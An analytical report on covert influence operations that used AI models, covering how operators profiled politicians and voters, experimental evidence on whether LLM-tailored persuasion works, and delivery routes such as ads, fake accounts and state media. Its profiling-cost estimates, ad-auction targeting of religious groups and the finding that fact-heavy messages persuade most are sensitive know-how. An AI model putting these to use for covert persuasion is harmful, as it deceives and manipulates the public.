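The third operation Anthropic found targeted the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. Anthropic attributes it with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). One person used Claude to research 18 members of the European Parliament and several prominent journalists, and to compile detailed personal files on them. The same person prepared dossiers on independent United Nations experts, known as special rapporteurs, who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

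The operator seems to have chosen these people for their positions and researched them afterwards. Operators who use trait inference usually estimate traits first and then choose targets. The 18 politicians are 2.5% of a 720-member parliament, but a campaign to influence one committee or resolution might not need more. Lobbyists kept similar files long before language models existed. Claude probably saved the operator research time rather than making a new kind of selection possible.

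Anthropic does not report that the operator used the files to write to the people in them. Several of the targeting lists were meant for senior UAE officials, and Anthropic could not confirm that any of the files reached their intended readers. Anthropic is also inconsistent about whether ghost-written testimony from another part of the operation was delivered. The overview of its influence cases describes the testimony as "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but the case study describes delivery only as a goal, and Anthropic could not confirm there that the testimony reached its audience.

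The public part of the operation was much cruder than the research. It used about 300 fake influencer accounts. On 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted nearly identical graphics linking the Sudanese branch of the Brotherhood to regional instability. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three because it was active on several social media platforms.

### Do deep profiles cover only a few people?

The four operations suggest a trade-off between how much an operator knows about each person (depth) and how many people the system covers (breadth). The table separates the datasets within GoLaxy and within the MEK-aligned operation because each operation worked at more than one level.

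| Operation and data | People covered | Fineness of segment | Evidence of use on real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoLaxy: Taiwanese household records | About 23 million | Households | None reported |
| Malaysian platform | Millions of voters | 222 constituencies | Fake accounts and a news site, but no reported message for a single constituency |
| GoLaxy: Hong Kong Twitter users | 180,000, narrowed to about 3,000 | Role in the political debate | The company's documents describe a campaign, which it denies |
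| GoLaxy: Taiwanese social media accounts | About 5,000 | Single accounts, in unclear detail | A Taiwanese official alleges use in the 2024 elections |
| GoLaxy: members of Congress | At least 117 | Individuals, in unknown detail | Former US officials report no evidence of a campaign |
| GoLaxy: Taiwanese politicians | 170 | Individuals, with career, party and religion | Recommended messages, with no proof of delivery |
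| MEK-aligned operation: social media profiles | Unknown | City, age, occupation, politics and arrest history | Instagram posts adjusted for different audiences |
| MEK-aligned operation: psychological files | Dozens | Individuals, from private conversations | Live conversations with an impersonated activist's contacts |
| UAE-directed operation | 18 members of the European Parliament, plus journalists | Individuals | Files prepared for officials, with no proof of delivery |

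The table broadly fits the pattern. The operators with data on millions of people knew little about each of them, and the most detailed files covered fewer than 200 people each. But these are only four operations, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or novel.

The pattern also partly reflects what the operators wanted. An election campaign in Malaysia has to win constituencies, so it makes sense to organise data by constituency. A government worried about criticism in the European Parliament has no reason to profile millions of Europeans. Politicians are also easy to research because much information about them is public. The gap between 170 detailed files and 23 million household records may reflect whom GoLaxy considered important rather than how many people it could profile.

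The 5,000 Taiwanese accounts are a better test because they fall between these extremes. The official who spoke to the Taipei Times said GoLaxy was using generative AI to study these people's data and appeared to be developing tools to examine their politics, values and religious beliefs. If GoLaxy had such information on all 5,000, it would have fairly deep profiles of about 30 times as many people as its files on politicians cover. But the official was describing tools in development, and nobody outside the company has shown how complete or accurate the profiles are.

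In June 2026, Anthropic found a commercial surveillance system that used Claude to profile people from their social media posts. Its user, apparently the Israeli-Singaporean company S2T, gave Claude about 25 posts at a time. Claude returned each author's location, political leaning and demographic group, with a confidence rating for each answer. An operator could profile more people by repeating this for any number of accounts. The system had only six demographic groups (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural), and these overlap, since a young soldier in Tehran fits three of them. The system was still a pilot when Anthropic banned the account, and there was no evidence that anyone had used the later stages of S2T's surveillance process on real targets.

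### An early stage or a lasting limit

One explanation for the trade-off is that operators have only begun to use models for profiling. Most of GoLaxy's dated documents come from before cheap and capable models were available, when a detailed file still took hours of an analyst's time. If a model reads 100 posts by each person, at 50 tokens a post, and writes a 200-token profile, each profile now costs 1.2 cents at the mid-range prices used earlier ($2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written). Profiling 5,000 people would cost $60 and profiling 23 million would cost about $276,000, either of which a government could easily afford.

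Evidence from surveillance also indicates that the number of people investigated can rise quickly. Anthropic describes a Chinese unit that collects intelligence on religious affairs. This work once needed many teams of analysts, but a single office now uses an AI assistant to carry out thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic doesn't say how detailed these investigations are, and watching someone is easier than persuading them. But an influence operation could use the same research, so it would be a mistake to treat a few dozen files as the most an operator can produce.

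The other explanation is that the limit comes from the data and will remain after the shortage of analysts ends. The $276,000 estimate assumes that all 23 million people have written 100 posts that the operator can read, which they have not. A household register can show where people live and who their relatives are, but not what they believe or which social media accounts are theirs. Cambridge Analytica had to match its personality scores to voter records for a similar reason. Without such a match, GoLaxy could not combine its broadest data with its most detailed data.

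Private conversations would fill some of these gaps, but they are hard to obtain in large numbers. The MEK-aligned operators got theirs by impersonating a man whose contacts trusted him. To reach a different group, they would need to impersonate someone that group trusts. A model can copy another activist's style in minutes, but each new impersonation carries the risk that a contact will check with the real person.

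Operators may also have little use for millions of detailed profiles. Anthropic found that an Iranian unit had used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts, which helped it narrow its monitoring to 39 opposition accounts. GoLaxy similarly looked for the few thousand people who shaped the debate in Hong Kong. If a small number of people influence everyone else, an operator may get more from studying them closely than from profiling the whole population.

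Both explanations are probably right about different parts of the process. The main obstacle to researching people who write a lot in public was the time it took, so operators will probably compile many more files on politicians, journalists and activists as models take over that work. People who post little will probably remain hard to profile for longer, because even better models will have little of their writing to analyze.

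## Whether tailored messages persuade more than general ones

The operators who profiled Taiwanese politicians and Malaysian constituencies presumably expected messages matched to their readers to work better than general ones. Their files can't show whether this is true, but researchers can test it in experiments that randomly assign who reads which message.

Such experiments can measure two quantities. The total effect of a message is the difference in opinion between people who read it and people who read nothing. The gain from tailoring is the difference in opinion between people who read a tailored message and people who read a general one arguing for the same position. Messages written by a language model can have a large total effect even if tailoring adds nothing.

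Suppose half of an audience is conservative and half is liberal, and an operator has two messages supporting the same policy, one about its low cost and one about its fairness. The table gives invented shifts in opinion, in percentage points.

| Who receives what | Conservatives | Liberals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the cost message | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Everyone gets the fairness message | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
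| Each group gets the message that suits it | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Each group gets the other group's message | 3 | 5 | 4.0 |

An operator who doesn't tailor would send everyone the cost message, so the gain from tailoring is 6.0 − 5.5 = 0.5 points. In general,

gain = Σₛ wₛ maxₘ e(m, s) − maxₘ Σₛ wₛ e(m, s)

where wₛ is segment s's share of the audience and e(m, s) is how far message m shifts that segment. If the same message works best on every segment, the gain is zero, however persuasive the message is.

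Many experiments compare matched messages with mismatched ones. This comparison shows that people respond differently to different messages, but it exaggerates the value of tailoring, because an operator who didn't tailor would send everyone a good general message rather than a mismatched one. In this example, the difference between matched and mismatched messages is 2 points, four times the gain from tailoring.

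### Messages matched to personality

Much of the evidence that tailoring makes messages more persuasive comes from matching them to personality, the method Cambridge Analytica advertised. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues ran seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 for an iPhone advertisement aimed at "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic", and another for someone reserved and quiet. Extraverts tended to prefer the first. The researchers found similar patterns for openness and, in appeals for climate action, for political ideology and some moral values. Of their 33 tests, 20 were statistically significant.

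Most of these tests compared matched messages with mismatched ones, and only the last experiment included general advertisements. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that the other experiments cannot separate the benefit of a match from the harm of a mismatch. The 297 participants in the last experiment had taken a personality test six to nine months earlier. ChatGPT wrote each of them an advertisement for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike trainers, both matched to the participant's most unusual trait. People who first saw the tailored Rome advertisement rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who first saw a general one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For the trainers, the differences were small and not statistically significant.

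The researchers had planned to use each person's whole profile, but ChatGPT wrote one sentence for each trait, which sounded artificial, so they used a single trait per person. Current models would probably combine traits more smoothly.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, used political advertisements and British participants, but only one trait, openness to experience. They chose ten real Facebook advertisements, used a language model to score how well each would appeal to open people, and calculated the mismatch between a person and an advertisement as

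mismatch = |z(person's openness) − z(advertisement's openness)|

where z means that each score is in standard deviations from its average. In two experiments, ratings of persuasiveness on a five-point scale fell by 0.07 and 0.08 for each extra standard deviation of mismatch. The researchers then had models rewrite advertisements in two versions, one for open people and one for less open people. With ChatGPT's versions the fall was 0.03. With GPT-3's it was 0.01, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The models' tailoring therefore had less than half the effect of the natural differences between real advertisements.

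Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects add up. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 people. But they count people as persuaded when their rating of the advertisement crosses the middle of the scale, which is much less than changing a vote. The researchers defend their use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. That correlation leaves about 83% of the variation unexplained.

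In three later studies of political advertisements, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of tailoring an advertisement to the viewer's personality (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025). They call the persuasive benefits of microtargeting "well-established", but that describes the research on ratings better than the research on opinions.

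### What the 81.2% figure compares

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the most widely quoted number in this field. In the study, 900 people held short online debates about American political and social questions against either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

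The researchers reported results as odds, meaning the chance that a participant ends above a given level of agreement with the opponent divided by the chance that they do not. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no data about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
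| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% figure therefore compares personalised GPT-4 with human debaters who did not have the data. It combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 isolates the second effect, an increase in odds of about 49%.

The original paper reported that this smaller difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that result in *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected P value is 0.07, and the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the experiment is compatible with anything from no gain to a very large one.

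Other papers often credit the whole result to tailoring. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, name the right comparison group but still write that personalisation raised the odds by 81.2%, and they used that figure to plan the size of their own experiment. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, cite the study as showing "the potency of personalization in dialogue" because GPT-4 beat a human in about two-thirds of debates. That share, 64.4%, is the same result converted from odds to a percentage (1.812 / 2.812), and it leaves out debates where the two were equally persuasive.

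In the debates, features such as analytical language and emotional tone were almost the same whether or not GPT-4 had data about its opponent. If the data helped, it probably did so by changing which arguments GPT-4 used rather than its style.

### Tests on political opinions

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) is one of the clearest tests because it included general, correctly tailored and wrongly tailored messages. Its 8,587 American participants reported ten traits: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. A control group read nothing. GPT-4 wrote each of the other participants a message of about 200 words on one of four issues, using one to nine of their traits, false traits, or none. The table gives the shift in opinion compared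 with the control group, in percentage points.

| Issue | General message | Tailored to the right traits | Tailored to the wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, correctly tailored messages were 1.37 points less persuasive than general ones, a difference that was statistically significant on China and NATO but not overall. Wrongly tailored messages had half the effect of general ones. Tailoring to more traits made no clear difference, and no single trait worked better than the others.

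The tailoring was detectable but weak. People who read correctly tailored messages were 4.3 points more likely than readers of the general message to say their message would appeal to someone somewhat like themselves. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may have little to do with the reader's traits. They also suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what groups believe or reduce each group to a single typical view, the same fault that makes simulated audiences unreliable.

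In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) report a similar result from two studies on controversial American issues. Neither messages customised to the reader nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a single general message.

By far the largest test is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for about nine minutes on average. The researchers tailored the messages in three ways. First, they put the person's initial opinion, and their explanation of it, into the model's instructions. Second, they trained models on conversations labelled with this information and nine demographic and political facts. Third, they used a separate model, trained on the same information, to pick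 the reply most likely to persuade that person.

Across all three methods, tailoring added 0.43 points, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The sample was large enough to show that the gain is probably real but small. Two other techniques required no data about the person. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points, or 27%, and training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%.

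Tailoring can also mean choosing among existing messages instead of writing new ones. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023). Hackenburg and Margetts say the study found that targeted messages had a significant advantage over untargeted ones, though this depended on the issue. Yet David Rand, one of its researchers, told MIT News that the team "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works". Both descriptions fit the study's finding that choosing messages by one trait worked as well as choosing by several. An operator might therefore gain from sending different messages to the left and the right, but gain nothing more from using a profile with ten traits.

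### Advertisements, donations and newer models

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments on donations, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each person read six social media posts for cancer charities and could keep a 10-cent bonus or share it among the charities. The researchers divided people into 24 groups by age, sex, politics and religiosity. Some posts, written by people or GPT-4.5, were tailored to the reader's group. Others were general or tailored to a nearly opposite group. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man might read a post written for a young, secular, left-wing woman.

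In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more money than general ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less than correctly tailored ones. In the second, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for general posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. This is one of the few gains in behavior over a general message, but it amounts to about a quarter of a cent. It also combines posts by people and by GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.5 posts were the same in both experiments, but the second used new human writers who wrote for people like themselves. The gain may therefore not be due to GPT-4.5.

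Readers' ratings of GPT-4.5's posts show more clearly that wrong tailoring lowered ratings, while correct tailoring did not raise them. In the second experiment, general posts averaged 4.94 out of 7, correctly tailored ones 4.93 and wrongly tailored ones 4.55. Wrong tailoring made no clear difference to ratings of the human-written posts, perhaps because the human writers relied less on the traits than the model did.

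Several newer studies of persuasive AI provide little evidence about tailoring. Meguellati and colleagues compared advertisements by models and human experts. When the advertisements were tailored to personality, people chose the model's version 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. In a separate experiment with general appeals, such as citing an authority, people chose the model's version 59.1% of the time. Neither experiment compared tailored advertisements with general ones.

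Dalmiere and colleagues showed 835 Americans texts on ten divisive issues. Texts that GPT-4 had personalised changed opinions no more than neutral text did. Because all the models' texts were personalised, the study doesn't measure how much tailoring adds, but it shows that a tailored text can have almost no effect overall.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. In the first of their two experiments, talking to a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20.3 points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. People also spent longer with the chatbot, since a typical conversation had seven turns and the video lasted a minute at most. The main results measure the total effect of persuasion, which seems to be growing as models improve, rather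 than the gain from tailoring. Nobody has shown whether that gain is growing too, and the newest models in the tests of tailoring date from the first half of 2025.

### Why the results differ

The table lists the tests that come closest to measuring the gain.

| Study | People | Traits | What tailored messages were compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, last experiment | 297 | Personality | General advertisement | Higher ratings for a trip, no clear gain for trainers |
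| Simchon and colleagues, ChatGPT experiment | About 800 | Openness | Mismatched advertisement | Slightly higher ratings |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Six demographic and political traits | GPT-4 without data | Odds up 49%, not significant |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | Ten demographic and political traits | General message | −1.37 points, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | Untailored conversation | +0.43 points |
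| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | 658 | Age, sex, politics, religiosity | General post | No clear gain in donations |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | 642 | Age, sex, politics, religiosity | General post | +2.6% of the bonus |

The studies disagree partly because they used different comparison groups. Simchon and colleagues did not test a general message, so their result could come entirely from mismatched messages putting people off. If Hackenburg and Margetts had left out their general message, they would also have seemed to find a benefit, because correctly tailored messages beat wrongly tailored ones by 1.71 points, though this difference was not statistically significant.

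Matz and colleagues, like Simchon and colleagues, mostly asked people to rate messages or say what they would pay, but a reader can find an advertisement appealing without changing their mind.

Tailoring messages to personality may also work better for products than for politics. An advertisement for a weekend in Rome can truthfully offer nightlife to an extravert and museums to someone curious. A policy on NATO has fewer aspects that would appeal to different personalities, and people often have an opinion about it already. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, the advantage of personalised GPT-4 over humans was no longer statistically significant on topics where opinions were strongest.

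The general messages also differed in strength. Matz and colleagues simply asked ChatGPT to "write a short ad" for the trip. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 that it was a political persuasion expert and should choose the most persuasive arguments it could. Their general message on China moved opinion by almost 12 points. To tailor such a message, a model may have to replace its best argument with a weaker one that seems to suit the reader.

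In a dialogue, even an untailored model can adapt. If someone objects that a policy would raise their rent, the model can reply about rent without any data collected in advance. This would shrink the measured gain from tailoring in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, whose conversations averaged seven turns. Having less room to adapt might help explain the larger estimate by Salvi and colleagues, whose GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each of three stages and had little chance to learn about its opponent. But with an interval that wide, their estimate may be high by chance.

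### Information or tailoring

Hackenburg and colleagues think that conversational AI persuades mainly by supplying information. They randomly assigned models one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, and the instruction to use facts and evidence worked best. They then counted the claims that could be fact-checked, whether true or false. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, and strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more. The correlation was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

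If this account is right, tailoring adds little to a message's persuasiveness. Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier research in which political messages had broadly similar effects on people with different traits. An operator would then gain more from finding or inventing more facts than from compiling more profiles. Olejnik draws this conclusion for influence operations in *Weaponising AI* (2026), partly from experiments by Lin and colleagues on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In those experiments too, models were less persuasive when told to avoid facts.

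Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who worked together on the personality experiments, defend tailoring. Teeny told Kellogg Insight, a business school magazine, that AI has allowed "the industrialization of influence", because it can write to each person the way a salesperson who knew them well would speak. In a published letter, they argued that Hackenburg and Margetts had found no gain from tailoring because GPT-4 had hardly personalised its messages and had used simple demographics instead of rich psychological traits.

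In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted the first point and said that later experiments might well find a gain. They rejected the second, replying that party, age, race and gender strongly shape political attitudes and that campaigns can obtain these facts, unlike psychological profiles. They added that they had measured changes in attitude, which several of the studies cited against them had not. Later work by Hackenburg and colleagues also weakened the objection about crude traits. It used people's own explanations of their opinions, which are about as relevant as data can be, and these still added less than a point.

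The information account also has a difficulty. Chen, Kalla and Le used the same information instruction and found no overall benefit. It helped some models slightly, but in the first experiment it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. This doesn't refute the link between claims and persuasion, because telling a model to use facts is different from the model supplying more of them. But an operator can't count on the instruction to work with every model.

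The 2026 review *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* judges that recent findings support AI microtargeting more strongly than early ones did. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the experiments described here. The largest one, from 2025, found a gain of less than half a point, and the most quoted result in favour of tailoring lost its statistical significance in 2026. The main recent evidence for tailoring is Caffier and colleagues' second experiment. Overall, the evidence favours information over tailoring for changing opinions on public policy, though the case for tailoring is stronger for products and charity appeals.

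The two accounts also partly overlap. Choosing which facts to give farmers and which to give commuters is a form of tailoring, and a model with dozens of facts available can make that choice during a conversation.

### What a wrong guess costs

In these experiments, participants supplied their own traits, so the model's information was almost always right. An operator usually has to infer them. The expected gain from tailoring to an inferred trait is

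p·g − (1 − p)·b

where p is the chance that the trait is right, g is the gain over a general message if it is right, and b is the loss if it is wrong. Tailoring pays only when p is greater than b / (g + b).

Hackenburg and colleagues' result gives g = 0.43. Hackenburg and Margetts' results give b = 6.20 − 3.12 = 3.08. These numbers come from different countries, and from conversations in one case and written messages in the other, so combining them gives only a rough illustration. The classifier in the earlier example was right about 15.5% of the people it flagged as members of a small religious minority:

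0.155 × 0.43 − 0.845 × 3.08 ≈ −2.54 points

For a trait that half the population has, the same classifier was right about 90% of those it flagged:

0.9 × 0.43 − 0.1 × 3.08 ≈ +0.08 points

The operator loses heavily in the first case and gains almost nothing in the second. Choosing a district where 20% of people belong to the minority raises p to 0.69, but the operator still loses about 0.66 points.

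The table shows how much depends on g and b.

| Assumption | g | b | Result at p = 0.155 | Result at p = 0.9 | Tailoring pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.43 | 3.08 | −2.54 | +0.08 | p = 0.88 |
| Larger gain, at the limit Hackenburg and colleagues found | 1.00 | 3.08 | −2.45 | +0.59 | p = 0.75 |
| Smaller loss | 0.43 | 0.60 | −0.44 | +0.33 | p = 0.58 |
| Both numbers from Hackenburg and Margetts | −1.37 | 3.08 | −2.81 | −1.54 | Never |

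The loss is the less certain number. The P value that Hackenburg and Margetts report implies a range for b of roughly 0.6 to 5.6 points. Real mistakes may also be milder than the ones they tested. Their messages used up to nine false traits at once, whereas a classifier that gets someone's religion wrong may get their age and sex right. People whom a classifier wrongly assigns to a group probably also resemble that group in some way. On the other hand, Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 not to mention the reader's traits, and a message that wrongly addresses the reader as a fellow believer could do more damage.

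The donation results in Caffier and colleagues' second experiment are much more favourable to tailoring. The gain g was 2.6% of the bonus and the loss b only 0.1%, so tailoring would increase donations on average even at p = 0.155. But ratings of GPT-4.5's posts in the same experiment showed no gain and a clear loss. Until researchers measure b more precisely, nobody can say how accurate an operator's guesses need to be.

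An operator can limit the damage from wrong guesses by tailoring messages only for people whose traits the software infers with high confidence and sending everyone else the general message. Even when every trait is right, the main estimate of the gain from tailoring is 0.43 points, about a fifth of what the information instruction added in the same study.

### Nationality and religion

None of these experiments tailored messages to nationality. Where the papers name the participants' country, it is the United States or Britain. Lin and colleagues worked in Canada and Poland as well as the United States, but Olejnik describes their main result, which appeared in all three countries, as being about total effects.

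Religion has received little more attention. Hackenburg and Margetts tested it as one of ten traits and found that tailoring messages to it worked no better or worse than tailoring them to any other. But only about 1,100 of their participants read a message tailored to a single correct trait, so roughly 110 would have read one based on religion alone, spread over four issues that had little to do with religion. Caffier and colleagues recorded how religious people were but not which religion they followed, and always combined this with three other traits. Real operators, including the Internet Research Agency and the Malaysian platform, have used religion much more directly.

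The experiments also don't test messages that urge different groups to do different things, as real operations do. In each experiment, the tailored messages argue for the same conclusion as the general message. The Internet Research Agency, by contrast, urged conservatives to vote and other groups to stay at home, which no general message could do. A small gain from tailoring arguments is therefore weak evidence of how useful it is to urge different groups to act differently.

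Translation is the clearest case where adapting a message to a nationality must help. A message in English can't persuade someone who can't read English, so the gain from translating it is the translated version's entire effect. If that version worked as well as Hackenburg and Margetts' general message did on Americans, the gain would be 6.2 points, more than 14 times what Hackenburg and colleagues found for tailoring to individuals. This supports the claim about coverage. It gives an operator a reason to publish one good message in 20 languages, but not to write a different one for every segment within each language.

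## How tailored messages reach the people they are meant for

In the experiments on tailoring, researchers paid people to read the messages, but the operator of an influence campaign has to find its own audience. It can buy advertisements, post from fake accounts, use a broadcaster, place articles in real publications, or plant claims that chatbots later repeat.

Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and later investigated influence operations for OpenAI, has called distribution the main challenge for such operations. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024), he said that AI lets operators produce more content and translate it better, but that they still struggle to get it in front of people in a credible way. If he is right, easier tailoring changes little until delivery becomes easier too.

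### Paid advertising

The Internet Research Agency picked its audiences from Facebook's list of interests. Advertisers can now leave most of that choice to the platform. They name a goal, such as clicks, along with a country and a budget, and the platform's software estimates how likely each user is to click. Each time there is space for an advertisement, advertisers compete for it in an automatic auction. Leaving out adjustments for quality, an advertisement's strength in that auction is

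value = bid per click × predicted chance of a click

Suppose an operator bids $1 a click to advertise a false story about a plan to close mosques. If the software predicts a 4% chance that one user will click and a 1% chance that another will, the advertisement is worth 4 cents in the auction for the first user and 1 cent in the auction for the second. It wins only the first auction if rival advertisements are worth 2 cents in each. As clicks come in, the software updates its predictions and shows the advertisement to more people who resemble those who clicked. If most of them are Muslims, the operator reaches Muslims without selecting a religion or inferring any user's religion.

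The software selects people who are likely to click, and people who want mosques closed may click as readily as the intended audience. The operator sees only totals, so it may never learn which group the message reached.

Doppelganger, a Russian operation that researchers exposed in 2022, built copies of newspaper sites such as *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel*, filled them with false articles, and relied heavily on Facebook advertisements to bring in readers. In *Influence by Design* (2025), the research groups CheckFirst, Reset Tech and AI Forensics counted more than 8,000 advertisements from July 2023 to October 2024 linked to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company behind the operation. The advertisements cost at least $338,000 and drew about 123,000 clicks, roughly 15 per advertisement. Each click therefore cost about $2.75. At the prices used earlier, generating an unchecked 500-token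 text costs half a cent, so one click cost as much as about 550 texts.

The Doppelganger campaign mainly chose its audiences by country and language. Planning documents that the US Justice Department published in 2024 list narrower American audiences, including Jews, people of Hispanic descent and gamers. The documents show whom the company behind the campaign wanted to reach, but not that it delivered a separate message to each group.

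Location data is a more direct way to select people by faith. Advertising firms can record which phones enter an area drawn on a map and show those phones advertisements later. In a 2025 filing under the US law on foreign agents, an American company working for Israel's foreign ministry disclosed a plan to do this around churches in western states. The filing named the sponsor, so the campaign was not covert, and it does not establish whether the advertisements were ever shown. The method needs no generative AI, and a phone's presence in a church during a service is probably better evidence of its owner's religion than most of the inferences described earlier.

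European Union law restricts how advertisers choose who sees their messages. Regulation 2024/900, which took full effect in October 2025, lets advertisers use personal data to target online political advertisements only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to that use. It bans profiling based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin, political opinions and religious beliefs, even with consent. The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing any advertisement, political or not, based on such profiling.

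These rules leave several gaps. Nationality is not on the list of sensitive data, although ethnic origin is. An advertiser can also buy space on a religious news site without using anyone's personal data. Most importantly, the consent rule works only if someone recognises an advertisement as political, and a covert operator has a strong motive to disguise it. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising in the EU, which closed that route to honest campaigns, but a covert operator can still buy advertisements that pass as commercial ones. The advertising rules also do not cover unpaid posts from fake accounts.

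### Fake accounts

An operator with fake accounts can choose an audience by joining a discussion, using a hashtag or replying to particular people. Posting costs little, but a new account depends on the platform's ranking software or other users to spread most of its posts.

In Kenya, one person used Claude to write political tweets in batches of exactly 50, meant to look like spontaneous public opinion. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic rated the campaign Category One because its posts stayed within a group of fake accounts and local influencers on one platform. The same person used an identical method to promote shops. Posts from the Malaysian platform's thousand accounts also failed to spread more widely, and some of the followers of LKM Company's news accounts on X were themselves fake.

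A fake account can target people most selectively through private messages. The MEK-aligned operators impersonated an activist, which let them choose each person they spoke to. They used an audience that somebody else had built, as operators also do on the more successful public routes.

### Broadcasters

Radio Lengo Songo broadcasts on 98.9 FM in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. Anthropic found a Russian speaker in Bangui using Claude to produce the station's daily pro-Russian and anti-French material in the style of a local journalist. The operator also got material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian state training programme for journalists in return.

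Anthropic rated this operation Category Four because the station aired the content every day and Telegram channels and local news outlets passed it on. It is a strong example of delivery but not of targeting, since everyone within range of an FM transmitter can hear the same programme, whatever their politics or religion. The operator can select listeners only by place and language. Anthropic gives no listening figures.

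Four other users wrote for Russian state media, including Sputnik's services for Moldova, Latin America and Africa, and RT's English-language newsroom. One of them, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, turned Romanian and Moldovan news, opinion polls and opposition posts into articles in Russian. Their language and subject narrow the audience to Russian speakers interested in Moldova, a smaller group than a national audience but still one with many different views.

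According to Anthropic, state media gave the operations it studied their widest authentic reach. An outlet's large audience does not guarantee a large audience for each story, though, and the evidence for the reach of individual items is thinner. Investigators matched some of Claude's output to material that had aired, but the only audience figure they report for matched text is about 2,000 views of a Telegram post. They could not tell how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude.

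### Articles in real publications

An operator without a news outlet can try to place articles in someone else's. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes users in China who generated long articles in Spanish that Latin American news sites then published. Almost all the sites credited the articles to an individual, and some linked that individual to a Chinese company.

In October 2026, OpenAI described two larger cases in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It named the Iranian one Bogus Bylines. The operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and pitched the articles to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between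 July 2025 and October 2026. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook.

The same operation also generated social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies. The articles and comments are useful to compare because the operators used the same AI service for both and wrote about similar subjects. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Across the 30 covert operations the company has exposed, those that got content into real media outlets also tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

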